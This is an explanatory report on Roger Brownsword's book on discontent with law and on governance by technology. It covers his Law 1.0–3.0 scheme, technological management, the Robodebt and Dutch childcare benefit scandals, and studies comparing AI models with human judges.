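# Roger Brownsword's "Technology, Humans, and Discontent with Law"

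## What does the book argue, and what earlier work does it build on?

*Technology, Humans, and Discontent with Law: The Quest for Better Governance* is a work of legal theory by Roger Brownsword, published by Routledge in November 2023 and dated 2024. Brownsword has been an academic lawyer for more than fifty years and holds professorships at King's College London and Bournemouth University. He worked on contract law and bioethics before turning to technology, and he and Han Somsen were the founding general editors of the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*.

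Brownsword writes about what he calls law's governance, which means governing people by rules that humans make, apply and enforce. According to the publisher's description, he traces people's discontent with it to the fact that law is a human enterprise, to its reliance on rules and to the variety of views in any community, and then considers whether technology could govern better. He argues that new technologies give people new grounds for complaint about law's authority, ineffectiveness and policies, but also promise more effective and efficient ways of keeping order. He concludes that law's governance is imperfect and that humans are right to look for something better. But he expects them to be torn when the alternative is a technology that seems to perform better, and he thinks the technological future is still unclear.

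The book has 35 chapters in some 240 pages. After five preliminary chapters, Part One deals with law in a "low-tech" world and Part Two with law in a "high-tech" one. Brownsword groups the chapters of each part under three "Billboards". In Part One, these cover the nature of our discontent, its causes and its reasonableness. In Part Two, they cover how technology provokes discontent, how technology eases it, and human ambivalence about the result. Part One has chapters on law's authority, promise, positions, performance and practitioners, and Part Two begins by revisiting these five topics to take account of technology.

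Brownsword restated the book's argument in two open-access articles, *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* (2024) and *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology* (2025). He also discussed the book with Peruzzo, Vilaça and colleagues in *On Technological Innovation, Inequality, Regulations and Governance* (2025). This account is based on those three texts, the publisher's description and the table of contents.

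### Technological management

The main rival to law in Brownsword's work is technological management, a term he defined in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019). The legal theorist William Lucy quotes the definition in *Law School 2061* (2022), a review essay on that book and its successor. Technological management is the use of technology to control a risk, either by making an unwanted action impossible, as when a car cannot exceed the speed limit, or by excluding the people who might break a rule or be harmed when someone else does. It typically works through the design of products or places or the automation of processes.

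Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, places regulatory technologies on a spectrum from soft to hard. Surveillance cameras are at the soft end because they make detection more likely but leave the rule in place, and people can still break it. Technological management is at the hard end because it aims to prevent wrongdoing in advance rather than punish or compensate afterwards. Drivers under technological management learn only what they can and cannot do, whereas under a rule they learn what they ought to do and remain able to do otherwise.

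Theorists disagree about whether technology that rules out non-compliance is normative. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, contrast Brownsword with the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that such technology has its own normativity, different from that of law. Brownsword holds that nothing normative is left once designers have removed the choice of whether to comply.

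People do not always welcome such measures, even when the safety case is strong. Brownsword recalls a 1970s American proposal for cars that would not move unless the occupants had fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that the device would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries. Congress rejected the proposal, largely because legislators saw the private car as a private space.

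### Gatwick and the three kinds of legal thinking

Shortly before Christmas 2018, London's Gatwick Airport closed for two days after witnesses reported one or more unauthorised drones near the airfield. Nobody filmed a drone, and Lucy notes that some people doubt there was one. Brownsword opened his book *Law 3.0* (2020) with the episode because the reactions to it illustrate three ways of thinking about a social problem.

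Law 1.0 is the application of established legal principles to a set of facts. English law already banned drones from zones around airfields, so the Law 1.0 approach is to find the operator, show that the flight broke the ban and impose the penalty. Judges and advocates are trained to think this way. They try to fit new things into existing categories, asking for instance whether an email counts as an instantaneous communication in contract law.

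In Law 2.0, ministers and regulators ask whether the rules serve their purpose and, if not, how to redesign them. They have little concern for whether a new rule coheres with the rest of the law. For example, the British Airline Pilots' Association told reporters that the exclusion zones were too small and the police too lax. The government agreed that the rules were unfit, extended the no-fly zone to three miles, and gave the police new powers.

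Law 3.0 adds technology to the available responses, either alongside the rules or in place of them. After Gatwick, some people wanted drones whose software would keep them out of a mapped area around an airfield. By May 2019, Lucy reports, Britain's air traffic service was describing this technique, called geo-fencing, as standard in most modern high-end drones. Unlike geo-fencing, Law 1.0 and Law 2.0 share two features that Lucy identifies: they leave people room to disobey, and they work indirectly, through people's own reasoning about what to do.

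In a review of *The Future of Governance*, Döker (2025) explains that Brownsword adapted the numbering from *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on artificial intelligence. Döker also distinguishes two developments that lead into Law 3.0. Automated governance keeps the rules but has machines apply them or decide cases in place of human officials, while technological management does away with the rules. The rest of this report uses "governance by technology" to cover both.

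Brownsword describes two waves of disruption to law. The first began with industrialisation and exposed faults in the content of the rules. From the middle of the nineteenth century, English and American courts allowed convictions for selling adulterated food or polluting waterways without proof of intent, although the traditional view was that a crime requires a guilty mind. Later, new technologies exposed gaps that called for legislation. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in 1978, and Parliament passed a purpose-built statute on fertility treatment and embryo research in 1990. In the second wave, which Brownsword associates with the present century, the question is whether to rely on rules at all.

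### From the two coasts to the question of respect

Brownsword had been weighing rules against technology since long before Gatwick. In *Code, control, and choice* (2005), he based a thought experiment on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's contrast between East Coast regulation, which works through traditional law, and West Coast regulation, which works through code. On Brownsword's West Coast, technology handles every risk and nobody can do wrong. He weighted the choice heavily in its favour by assuming that the regulators there always mean well and even build in compliance with whatever moral code the person choosing prefers. He still could not choose it, and concluded that "there is a sense that the West Coast is a place to avoid", a sentence he quoted in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (2006).

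The 2006 article tried to explain why and to find a compromise. Citizens on the East Coast have a say in the rules and then decide whether to obey them, while on the West Coast they can do neither. Brownsword considered a regime that would use technology only to detect offences and catch offenders. He objected that near-certain detection would make people obey out of fear rather than because they saw that the act was wrong, and that it would not stop a murderer who was willing to accept the punishment. He also considered designing out only the most serious crimes, but again reached no firm conclusion. He told Peruzzo and colleagues, however, that most of the people he asked knew at once which coast they wanted, and that they split about evenly.

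The two books that followed are more practical. In *Law, Technology and Society*, Brownsword largely took the spread of technological management as given and considered how it would affect the legal rules and ideas that lawyers have inherited. He proposed that lawyers treat legal rules as one part of a larger regulatory environment, extend the Rule of Law (the ideal that arbitrary power should be restrained) to power that officials or companies exercise through design, and rethink crime, tort and contract accordingly. *Law 3.0* condensed this thinking into 27 short chapters. In a review, Downey (2021) calls it a "reflective and synthesised account".

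The emphasis was changing by 2021, when Brownsword and Somsen (2021) wrote in an editorial for their journal that Law 3.0 might move both rules and humans away from the centre of the legal enterprise. *Law, authority, and respect* (2022) then examined how successive technologies upset law's claim to authority, beginning with activity in cyberspace that escapes national legal systems. Brownsword treated the subject at book length in *Technology, Governance and Respect for the Law* (published in September 2022 but dated 2023), which reconsidered the demand that people respect the law simply because it is the law. He concluded that any government by humans will meet reservations and resistance, but that the question of respect no longer arises under government by machines.

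Those reservations led directly to the book on discontent. Brownsword told Peruzzo and colleagues he had noticed that some were more serious than others. It is a serious complaint that the courts are open to the poor in form but not in practice, and a lesser one that a law takes a position one would not have chosen, since it has to take some position and cannot please everybody. He therefore began the book by identifying the kinds of discontent in a low-tech setting, before considering what technology would make worse or better.

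The book reverses the order of inquiry in Brownsword's books of 2019 and 2020. In those, he starts with new technological tools and works out how lawyers and legal ideals should adapt to them. Here he starts with people's dissatisfaction with law and compares governing by law with governing by technology. He had already made this comparison in 2005, using an imagined East Coast and West Coast, but the West Coast was deliberately ideal and the East Coast was only a rough sketch of ordinary regulation. In the later book he examines law's failings in detail and also counts the discontent that technology causes, which makes the comparison fairer.

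### Lucy's objection to the three stages

Lucy admires Brownsword's books of 2019 and 2020 but thinks their history is wrong. He attributes the criticism to imaginary legal historians in 2061, who see one clean break where Brownsword saw a gradual passage through three stages. Law 1.0 came before the break, and what Lucy calls the regulatory paradigm came after it and was fully formed by the late 1970s. Under this paradigm, regulators treat anything that looks like a social ill as a problem and whatever works as a solution, like a mechanic fixing a fault. On this account, Law 2.0 and Law 3.0 share a single outlook but use different tools. Lawyers did not recognise the change as it happened, but Lucy thinks it explains their unease in those decades about becoming mere technicians serving their clients.

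His other evidence is much older. In 1751 Parliament had four select committees review the accumulated statutes on trade, highways, felonies and the poor. Critics of the time objected to the bulk of legislation and to its incoherence, because lawmakers pursued one goal at a time without considering how the resulting acts fitted together. Law 2.0 provokes the same worry, but these critics raised it well before Law 2.0 is supposed to have existed.

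One reply is that Brownsword is describing mindsets that exist side by side, not periods. His short essay *Law 3.0: A Conversation for the New Decade* (2020) gives good support for this. It presents Law 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 as conversations, says that Law 1.0 is still going on, and describes Law 3.0 as joining the other two and only partly eclipsing them. Downey likewise reads them as "separate but coexisting". On this reading, the events of 1751 don't count against Brownsword's account, because legislators were thinking about purposes and their critics about coherence, much as they do now.

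This reply, however, fits poorly with the same essay's chronology, which begins with a time when Law 1.0 was the only conversation and brings in Law 2.0 with industrialisation. The year 1751 is early for that. Technological fixes are not recent either. Brownsword allows that the willingness to use them may go back to the first locks on doors. Downey, who gives the example of concrete barriers between lanes of traffic, complains that Brownsword should have made more of his own remark that Law 3.0 is partly "an old story". The three categories remain useful for sorting responses to a problem like the Gatwick drones, but they are a poor guide to when each kind of response began.

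The claim about a clean break is harder to dismiss, because Brownsword agrees that Law 2.0 and Law 3.0 share a preoccupation with what works. He and Lucy disagree about which difference matters. Lucy sorts by outlook, which groups a policy-driven statute with the geo-fence. Sorting by whether people can still disobey groups the statute with the rest of the law, and Lucy's own remarks about the room that Law 1.0 and Law 2.0 leave for disobedience support this grouping. The book on discontent depends only on sorting by disobedience, since it compares rules with technology, and an act of Parliament is a rule whatever its motive. Lucy's objection therefore weakens the earlier books more than this one. His defence of traditional law is a separate argument that does not depend on dates. Ződi and Bódig, who also warn against exaggerating the novelty of the change, expect the balance between law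 and code to shift but do not expect one to replace the other.

### Law as one governance project among several

Since 2024 Brownsword has moved further from the idea that law is the natural starting point. In *The Future of Governance* (2024), an introduction for students, he treats law as a subset of governance. Döker explains that this changes how Brownsword reads Lessig's claim that "code is law". Lessig's phrase raises code to the level of law, as though law were the highest form of control. Brownsword treats both as forms of governance, so he does not need to settle whether code is really law.

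*Law, Technology and Governance* (2025) extends this into a classification of "governance projects". Normative projects, which include law, regulation and ethics, work by telling people what they ought to do. Others are non-normative, such as control through design, and hybrids combine rules with tools. In *Five conversations* Brownsword adds social norms, markets and religion to the list, and draws on the 2023 book to describe the problems that governance by law faces. The complaints against law that he collected in that book are now treated as the difficulties of one project among several, and he measures every project against a general standard of good governance.

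## Why are people discontented with law, and when is that reasonable?

The complaints in Part One are about law's authority, promise, positions, performance and practitioners, and about access to justice, which has its own chapter. Brownsword covers the same range more briefly in his 2024 article on the governance dilemma. The most radical critics reject the authority of those who govern because they see law as protecting historic privilege, colonial force and the propertied classes.

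People disagree about how much a legal system should promise. The minimum is order, meaning that officials apply known rules consistently and nobody rules by whim or force. Some people want only this. Others also want democratic decisions and protection against unjust rules, since officials can apply an unjust rule consistently. Still others fear that a system that promises all of these will be unable to reconcile them.

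Complaints about positions concern the content of the law, on anything from euthanasia to walking a dog in the park. Liberal policies do not end these complaints, because libertarians find such policies too intrusive in economic matters and people who want less individual choice find them too permissive in social ones. People also complain about officials. Lawyers have a bad reputation, and Brownsword told Peruzzo and colleagues that much of today's discontent is with politicians. As a student in the 1960s, he was taught that law and politics were quite separate, although politicians were already making most English law through legislation. Delay, difficulty and cost also prevent many citizens from getting justice.

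### How law underperforms

Brownsword analyses law's performance in the most detail. Using order as the benchmark, he asks whether the law's guidance is clear, whether officials apply it consistently, whether enough people comply, and whether the rules achieve what their makers wanted without side effects.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government changed its restrictions on gatherings, distancing, masks and self-isolation so often that people trying to comply could not be sure what the rules were. Brownsword remarks that even the Prime Minister seemed confused by his own rules. The volume of regulation also creates uncertainty, as do judges who pass inconsistent sentences. Some of the uncertainty is deliberate, because legislators use vague standards such as "reasonableness" or "good faith" to let officials do justice as circumstances change. People who want predictability above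 all will count that as a failure, though it may be acceptable to those who want fair results.

Weak compliance has three sources. The first is resistance by the governed. People break a rule because they gain from it, because they think obeying would be wrong, or because they follow something else, such as a professional code or their workmates' example. The second is complicity among those who govern, through corruption or through capture, in which regulators come to serve the interests they are supposed to control. Brownsword cites the economist Thomas Hazlett's argument that the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, tended to favour a few large incumbents when it allocated radio and television frequencies, while citing technical reasons and the public interest. The third is outside interference, which can be hostile, as with disinformation, or not, as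 when an assisted-dying facility in Switzerland puts pressure on other countries' criminal law simply by being available.

Rules can also be ineffective or harmful. Governments seem bound to lose the war on recreational drugs, and some rights are worthless because enforcing them costs the intended beneficiaries too much. New duties to tenants can drive landlords out of the market and create a housing shortage, and measures to protect children can discourage volunteers or lead social services to remove children who were never at risk. Better compliance would not prevent these harms, since a landlord who sells up, for example, has obeyed the law.

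### The three causes

Brownsword traces all this to a combination of human nature, rules and plurality. Humans are both selfish and selfless, and they tend to think in the short term. Officials share these traits, which is why corruption and capture are among the complaints. Self-interest leads to lawbreaking only where there is an opportunity, and rules provide one because people can break them. Plurality would cause discontent even if everybody obeyed, because people press for their own preferences and values, and where these differ, every law disappoints someone. In *Five conversations*, Brownsword adds that law mainly reacts to wrongdoing after the event, so its corrective efforts are always second best.

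Brownsword uses the term "affordances" for the openings that a rule leaves, and he distinguishes two kinds using the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. An interpretive affordance is an opening to read a rule in more than one way, and this law has several. It is unclear whether "injure" and "harm" mean the same thing. If "harm" is the broader term, the law oddly protects people more against a robot's inaction than against its actions. The law also doesn't specify what a robot should do when it can save one person only by sacrificing another.

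Brownsword then imagines the same sentence as the first rule for humans. The puzzles would remain, but people could also understand the rule and injure somebody anyway. This is the practical affordance, which he considers the more important one. Lawyers are used to dealing with vague wording and can reduce it through better drafting, but drafting can't stop a driver from speeding or a thief from stealing.

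That account convincingly explains why people break rules, but it explains less of the discontent Brownsword describes. The trouble with the pandemic rules was that people willing to follow them could not, and someone who hates the law on abortion is usually not complaining that others can disobey it.

### A standard for judging complaints

Explaining why people are discontented does not show whether their discontent is reasonable. The titles of the last group of chapters in Part One pair bad governance with reasonable discontent and good governance with unreasonable discontent, so the answer depends on what counts as good governance. Brownsword starts from what every human community needs. He asked Peruzzo and colleagues to imagine humans arriving on Earth for the first time, with the knowledge and skills of 2024 and very different plans and values. He suggested that they would go their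 separate ways but would all agree not to endanger human life on the planet or the possibility of forming communities there.

Brownsword expresses these foundational conditions as three imperatives: to protect the planet's capacity to support human life, to preserve peaceful co-existence within and between communities, and to respect the conditions for human agency, meaning people's capacity to choose and pursue their own purposes. He gave more detail in *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* (2021), a chapter on health research. People need food, water, shelter and protection against contagious disease and assault. They also need enough trust in others and enough predictability to make plans instead of merely defending themselves. The 2021 list has a separate entry for the conditions of moral agency in place of peaceful co-existence, so the contents of the category are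 not entirely settled.

Those who govern have responsibilities at three levels. The most important is to maintain the foundational conditions, which bind every community whether or not its members recognise them. The community's fundamental values, which give it its particular identity, come second. Brownsword suggests that social solidarity is the value underlying Britain's National Health Service, and that there would be uproar if a government offered access to patients' data as part of a transatlantic trade deal. The lowest level is the everyday work of balancing legitimate interests.

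A higher level always outweighs a lower one, which Brownsword calls "lexical priority", a term he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. His example is the precautionary principle in the Rio declaration of 1992, under which governments should protect the environment even when they are not certain that harm will occur. Critics object that precaution costs money and inconveniences business, but in Brownsword's scheme these objections fail because they are lower-level and the duty to take precautions is at the highest level.

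At the lowest level, there may be no right answer. In considering non-invasive prenatal testing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, weighed the interest of pregnant women and their partners in informed choice against the interests of disabled people and future children in equality and inclusion. It recommended a fairly restrictive approach. Brownsword finds this acceptable because the Council consulted widely and reasoned in good faith, but he says he could have defended a much more permissive recommendation in exactly the same terms.

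### Unaffordable courts and unwelcome laws

The standard helps explain why Brownsword takes complaints about unaffordable courts more seriously than complaints about unwelcome laws. In the interview he did not say which level the complaint about courts belongs to. It belongs at least to the second in a community that counts equality before the law among its fundamental values. It may reach the first if poor people cannot get protection against violence, or cannot plan because they cannot enforce agreements. Their discontent is reasonable, and a government cannot answer it simply by saying that legal aid is expensive.

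Someone who dislikes the law on gambling usually has a weaker complaint. If the legislators consulted properly and chose a defensible compromise, they did what the third level requires. Disappointment is natural, but it is not a reasonable complaint against law's governance. The complaint would be reasonable if the legislators had been serving a sponsor.

The contrast is harder to apply when people disagree about which level an issue belongs to. Opponents of abortion and defenders of a right to it may both see the matter as one of fundamental values, and neither side will accept a loss as a routine compromise. Brownsword recognises that communities dispute the meaning of their values. He suggested to Peruzzo and colleagues that local decisions could ease such conflicts, as when areas of Wales voted separately on whether pubs could open on Sundays. The interviewers replied that local control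 over reproductive rights would work badly in Brazil, where it would leave some women at the mercy of patriarchal communities, and Brownsword accepted the point. His standard works best when people already agree on their fundamental values, but some of the most intense discontent comes from disagreement about them.

*Five conversations*, which appeared after the book, adds a list of duties for those who govern and those who are governed. According to Brownsword, those who govern should act with integrity and in the community's interests, resist putting efficiency ahead of legitimacy, observe the community's fundamental values and maintain the foundational conditions. The governed should allow for the limits and stresses of law's governance and respect the best efforts of those who govern. They should also demand respect for fundamental values, raise questions about the foundational conditions,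 and express their discontent without damaging those conditions.

The same article applies the distinction between foundational conditions and fundamental values to a case that a Swiss association of older women won at the European Court of Human Rights in April 2024. The Court held that Switzerland's inadequate response to climate change breached the applicants' right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Brownsword prefers the majority's decision to the dissent but thinks the majority gave the wrong reason. He sees a habitable climate as a precondition of the right to private life, not part of its content. He argues that anyone may raise a question about the foundational conditions before any court, and that the court arguably has a responsibility to decide such questions until a proper institution exists to deal with them.

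### What surveys add

Brownsword says in the 2024 article that he brings no new empirical findings. The survey evidence for his claims is clearest on access to justice. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, published a 2023 survey of 17,688 people there, covering 34 kinds of legal issue. New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024) reports that two-thirds of adults had faced at least one issue in the previous four years, and that almost a third of those, more than 22% of the population, had not had it adequately resolved. Cost is part of the reason, but the Legal Services Consumer Panel told Parliament that people also lack the information they need to realise that they have a legal problem.

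In an American survey by Ipsos (2026), 89% said that people with more money should have the same legal rights as people with less. This supports treating unequal access to the law as a breach of a fundamental value, at least in the United States, although the question was about rights, not who can afford a lawyer. Only 36% thought that citizens and non-citizens should have the same rights, so agreement on equality has limits.

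The idea that discontent is growing everywhere has less support. Brownsword (2025), in *Law's Imperfect Governance*, writes of "our escalating discontent" and says that many people already hold law's governance in contempt. When the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American court organisation, polled 1,000 registered voters in November 2025, though, 62% had some or a great deal of confidence in state courts, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*. The figure was 61% in 2023 and 63% in 2024, according to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*. But more respondents than ever said that people do not experience the justice system equally.

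Gallup (2026) found in June that only 27% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court, and 17% in the criminal justice system. These figures are low partly because they leave out people who answered "some". Including them raises the figures to 59% and 58%. Even so, 36% had very little confidence in the Supreme Court and 39% in the criminal justice system, which gives some support to Brownsword's remark about contempt.

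A Gallup poll covered by Fortune (2024) found that Americans' confidence in their judicial system and courts had fallen by 24 percentage points in four years, to 35%, while most people in other wealthy countries still trusted theirs. Two of Brownsword's three causes, human nature and the use of rules, are more or less constant, so they cannot explain such a sudden change. He could point to the third, plurality, which varies in degree, and to the sharp political division of the period. But particular events, such as the end of the nationwide right to abortion, probably mattered too.

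Among people with direct experience of the courts, 35% told the pollster Pew that it had lowered their confidence and 14% that it had raised it, according to NCSC's *Dispelling three myths about public trust in the courts*. Court users were frustrated by the process, with its complex procedure and legal jargon, rather than by the judges and staff. This fits Brownsword's view that rules are a cause of discontent, but the difficulty here is understanding and using them. It has little to do with practical affordance, which he thinks matters more.

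### Can a strict ranking guide decisions?

In *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies*, Brownsword treats the ranking as a series of checks. Regulators first ask whether a technology threatens the foundational conditions, then whether it crosses one of the community's red lines, and only then balance the remaining interests. Almost every policy has some effect on the environment or on people's agency, but it fails the first check only if it threatens the foundational conditions. Building a courthouse, for example, adds to carbon emissions, but it passes because those emissions do not threaten the habitability of the planet. If all emissions counted as a harm at the first level, even a small increase would outweigh any improvement in access to justice.

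This makes the ranking workable, but someone must still decide how large or likely a danger has to be before it counts as a threat. A strict ranking was meant to avoid such judgements of degree, and precaution complicates them by requiring action on uncertain dangers. Small effects also accumulate, so regulators who checked each measure separately could approve every one and still undermine a foundational condition. Lucy argues, for example, that agency needs practice, like playing the piano, and that frequent use of technological management will leave less room for it.

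Brownsword admits that the ranking does not resolve conflicts within a level, and the pandemic shows how serious these can be. Protection against contagious disease and room for agency are both foundational conditions, so the ranking cannot determine how strict a lockdown should have been. People who found the restrictions confusing could reasonably complain that the guidance was unclear. People who understood the restrictions but thought them too severe could not rely on the ranking, and would have to argue about how much freedom it was worth giving up for protection.

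## Can technology govern better than law?

Technology promises to ease discontent with law, but it also adds to it. In his 2024 article on the governance dilemma, Brownsword finds new complaints in most of the old categories. Early internet users rejected law's authority over online spaces and wanted to govern those spaces themselves. He thinks people who spend time in virtual worlds may demand the same. Biotechnology has made law's positions more divisive. The philosopher Mary Warnock pointed out that embryology and genetics had made many things possible, and that people now had to ask whether they should do them. When a technique could help patients but some people think it compromises human dignity, any law on it will leave part of the community aggrieved.

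People also disagree about how cautious the law should be. Those who want to let innovators go ahead cite the lightly regulated early internet, and those who want precaution cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects after reaching the market under weak drug laws. Brownsword sees the same division between the European Union's approach to AI, which puts risk first, and Britain's, which favours innovation. He leans towards caution because the internet's present problems suggest to him that regulators should have tried harder to anticipate them.

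Law also becomes less effective. Cybercriminals work from places that national police cannot reach, and overseas shops can sell what local law forbids. Governments can respond with DNA profiling, facial recognition and other surveillance, but this raises a dispute over civil liberties. Brownsword cites a 2025 interview in which the former British prime minister Tony Blair called for digital identity cards and live facial recognition to tackle crime, benefit fraud and illegal immigration.

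The prospect of something better also makes existing law look worse. People who had accepted speeding as unavoidable may start to blame the law for it once manufacturers can build a car that will not exceed the limit.

### The golf club at Westways

Brownsword argues that if people break rules because rules leave them able to, a design that removes the opportunity prevents the offence. He makes this case with a story about Westways, a fictional golf club that buys some carts.

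At first the members drive the carts responsibly, out of consideration for one another. Then the membership changes, some drivers damage the greens, and the club bans carts from the greens and fines anyone who breaks the ban. This makes matters worse, because some members treat the fine as the price of driving where they like, and the moral pressure to respect other players weakens. Brownsword compares this to a 2000 study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, which found that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced fines.

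The club next installs cameras, which give members another reason to behave because they might get caught. The risk is small, since the cameras cover only parts of the course and old Joe, who watches the monitors, is easily distracted and will overlook an offence for a couple of beers. Some members mutter that the cameras are corroding trust. The cameras also record players cheating by gaining a few inches when they replace a ball, though the club didn't install them for that purpose. The members vote to remove the cameras.

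Finally, the club modifies the carts. A cart now sounds an alert if it gets too close to a green, and stops if the driver ignores the alert. This works, and members no longer need a reason to keep their carts off the greens, because they cannot drive there.

Westways is an easy case, however. Everyone at the club presumably wants undamaged greens, so the case hardly involves the plurality of values that Brownsword counts among the causes of discontent. If technology enforced one side's view of abortion, the other side would be as aggrieved as before and would also be unable to disobey. The risk at Westways is also easy for a machine to detect, since it depends only on where the cart is. The club has no such fix for the cheating, which presumably continues now that the cameras are gone.

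Brownsword leaves open whether the Westways story shows the future or is only a warning of human resistance to it. He asks how the members would have reacted to a robot that patrolled the greens and used lethal force against rule-breakers.

### Risk scores, eBay and airport gates

Beyond the golf club example, Brownsword considers three degrees of governance by technology. AI can assist officials, it can replace them, or technological management can leave them nothing to decide.

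His example of assistance is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis denied involvement in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. His sentencing report included a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge cited his high score among the reasons for refusing probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that this denied him due process. The Supreme Court disagreed but added caveats, and its Chief Justice stressed that the ruling allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it. Brownsword wonders whether judges can keep that critical distance in practice. He also notes the long dispute over whether such tools are racially biased even when they take no account of race.

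The evidence on whether risk scores improve on judges is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that human judges give too much weight to striking details and have particular trouble with high-risk defendants. Scoring tools may do better because they are more consistent. But in one study it covers, the PSA, an American pretrial risk tool, misclassified more people than judges deciding alone and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. The review also warns that some laboratory experiments overstate how well people judge, because participants were told at once whether each prediction was right. People did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback.

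Brownsword looks to private governance for an example of technology replacing officials. eBay's automated Resolution Centre handles millions of disputes a year. Most are small and repetitive, about goods that did not arrive or did not match their description, so they are far easier to automate than a criminal trial. Brownsword suggests that some public law might be suitable for automation too. He doubts that AI could readily recognise intent or recklessness, which prosecutors must prove for most serious crimes. But many regulatory offences need no proof of a guilty mind and usually lead to a fine, and he asks why people who accept that arrangement should object to a machine deciding the case.

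Brownsword also warns against mistaking prediction for judging. A machine may outperform people at predicting how an agreed rule will apply to agreed facts, but the parties to a real dispute usually agree on neither. The judge has to find the facts, infer what the parties intended, decide which rule applies and interpret contested concepts within it. A small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), suggests that a model's success at predicting outcomes is poor evidence that it can do the rest of a judge's work. Human annotators scored the reasoning that AI models gave in 60 instances, and the comprehensiveness of that reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the model had predicted the court's decision correctly (r = 0.08).

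Airports provide the example of technological management. Passengers remain subject to the criminal law, but their movement through the building is controlled by gates that open only after a scanner has read a boarding pass or recognised a face. Travellers are used to this and accept it for the sake of safety. Brownsword thinks designers will find such control easier to extend online than in ordinary physical spaces. A gate can make a decision impossible to disobey, but somebody or something still has to judge whom to let through. Airports also use AI to profile passengers and assess the risk they present.

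### The Dutch and Australian scandals

Brownsword cites two failures of automated governance, in Australia and the Netherlands, as reasons to scrutinize claims for the technology. The Australian scheme, Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. People with irregular work could easily appear to have under-reported their income, and they had to prove they owed nothing. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

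The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million, in addition to refunds and the A$112 million it had paid under an earlier settlement.

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. A risk-scoring model helped select applications for officials to check, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. But the 2020 parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* focused on ministers, civil servants, legislators and judges. Officials had demanded a full year's benefit back over small errors, and the highest administrative court upheld their reading of the law for years. The government resigned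 in January 2021. By 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

People made the worst mistakes in both countries. The Australian software calculated what officials wanted it to, and the Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. In the Netherlands, the harshest element was a policy that clerks could have carried out without a computer, although the model helped determine who suffered from it.

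This undermines any simple claim that technology removes human failings. It can remove the failings of the people it replaces, such as Joe's willingness to take a bribe, but the people who choose the policy and commission the software remain as fallible as before. Automation lets them apply a mistake to hundreds of thousands of people, and it can also remove someone who might have caught the mistake. Before Robodebt, officials often checked a discrepancy with the person's employer, which could have shown that a casual worker had reported each fortnight's pay correctly.

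Keeping a human involved is not enough either. Brownsword suggests that experiences like these may help the European Union maintain its restriction on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. But that restriction would have done little to help many of the Dutch parents, because officials made decisions in their cases and judges reviewed them.

### How well AI decides cases

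Robodebt used simple arithmetic, whereas large language models can read a case file and write a judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by repeating an experiment that others had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, and law students had shown the same pattern. The judges responded to sympathy and paid less attention to precedent.

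Prompting made no difference. In their summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran explain that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to take sympathy into account. Its responses noted the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a further experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a complicated dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner still doubts that this makes the models good judges, because they are rigid in the way law students are, and he suggested that we would not want law students to be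 judges.

Much larger experiments by Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, point the same way. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in about 50,000 decisions on short fictional cases. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide, but still far more rigid than people. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

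That consistency would answer the complaint about uneven sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, using fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences differed less from one another than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study takes as a sign of accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the judges may be too harsh or too lenient as a group, and anyone who always chose a middling sentence would do well on this test. These problems do not affect the finding about consistency.

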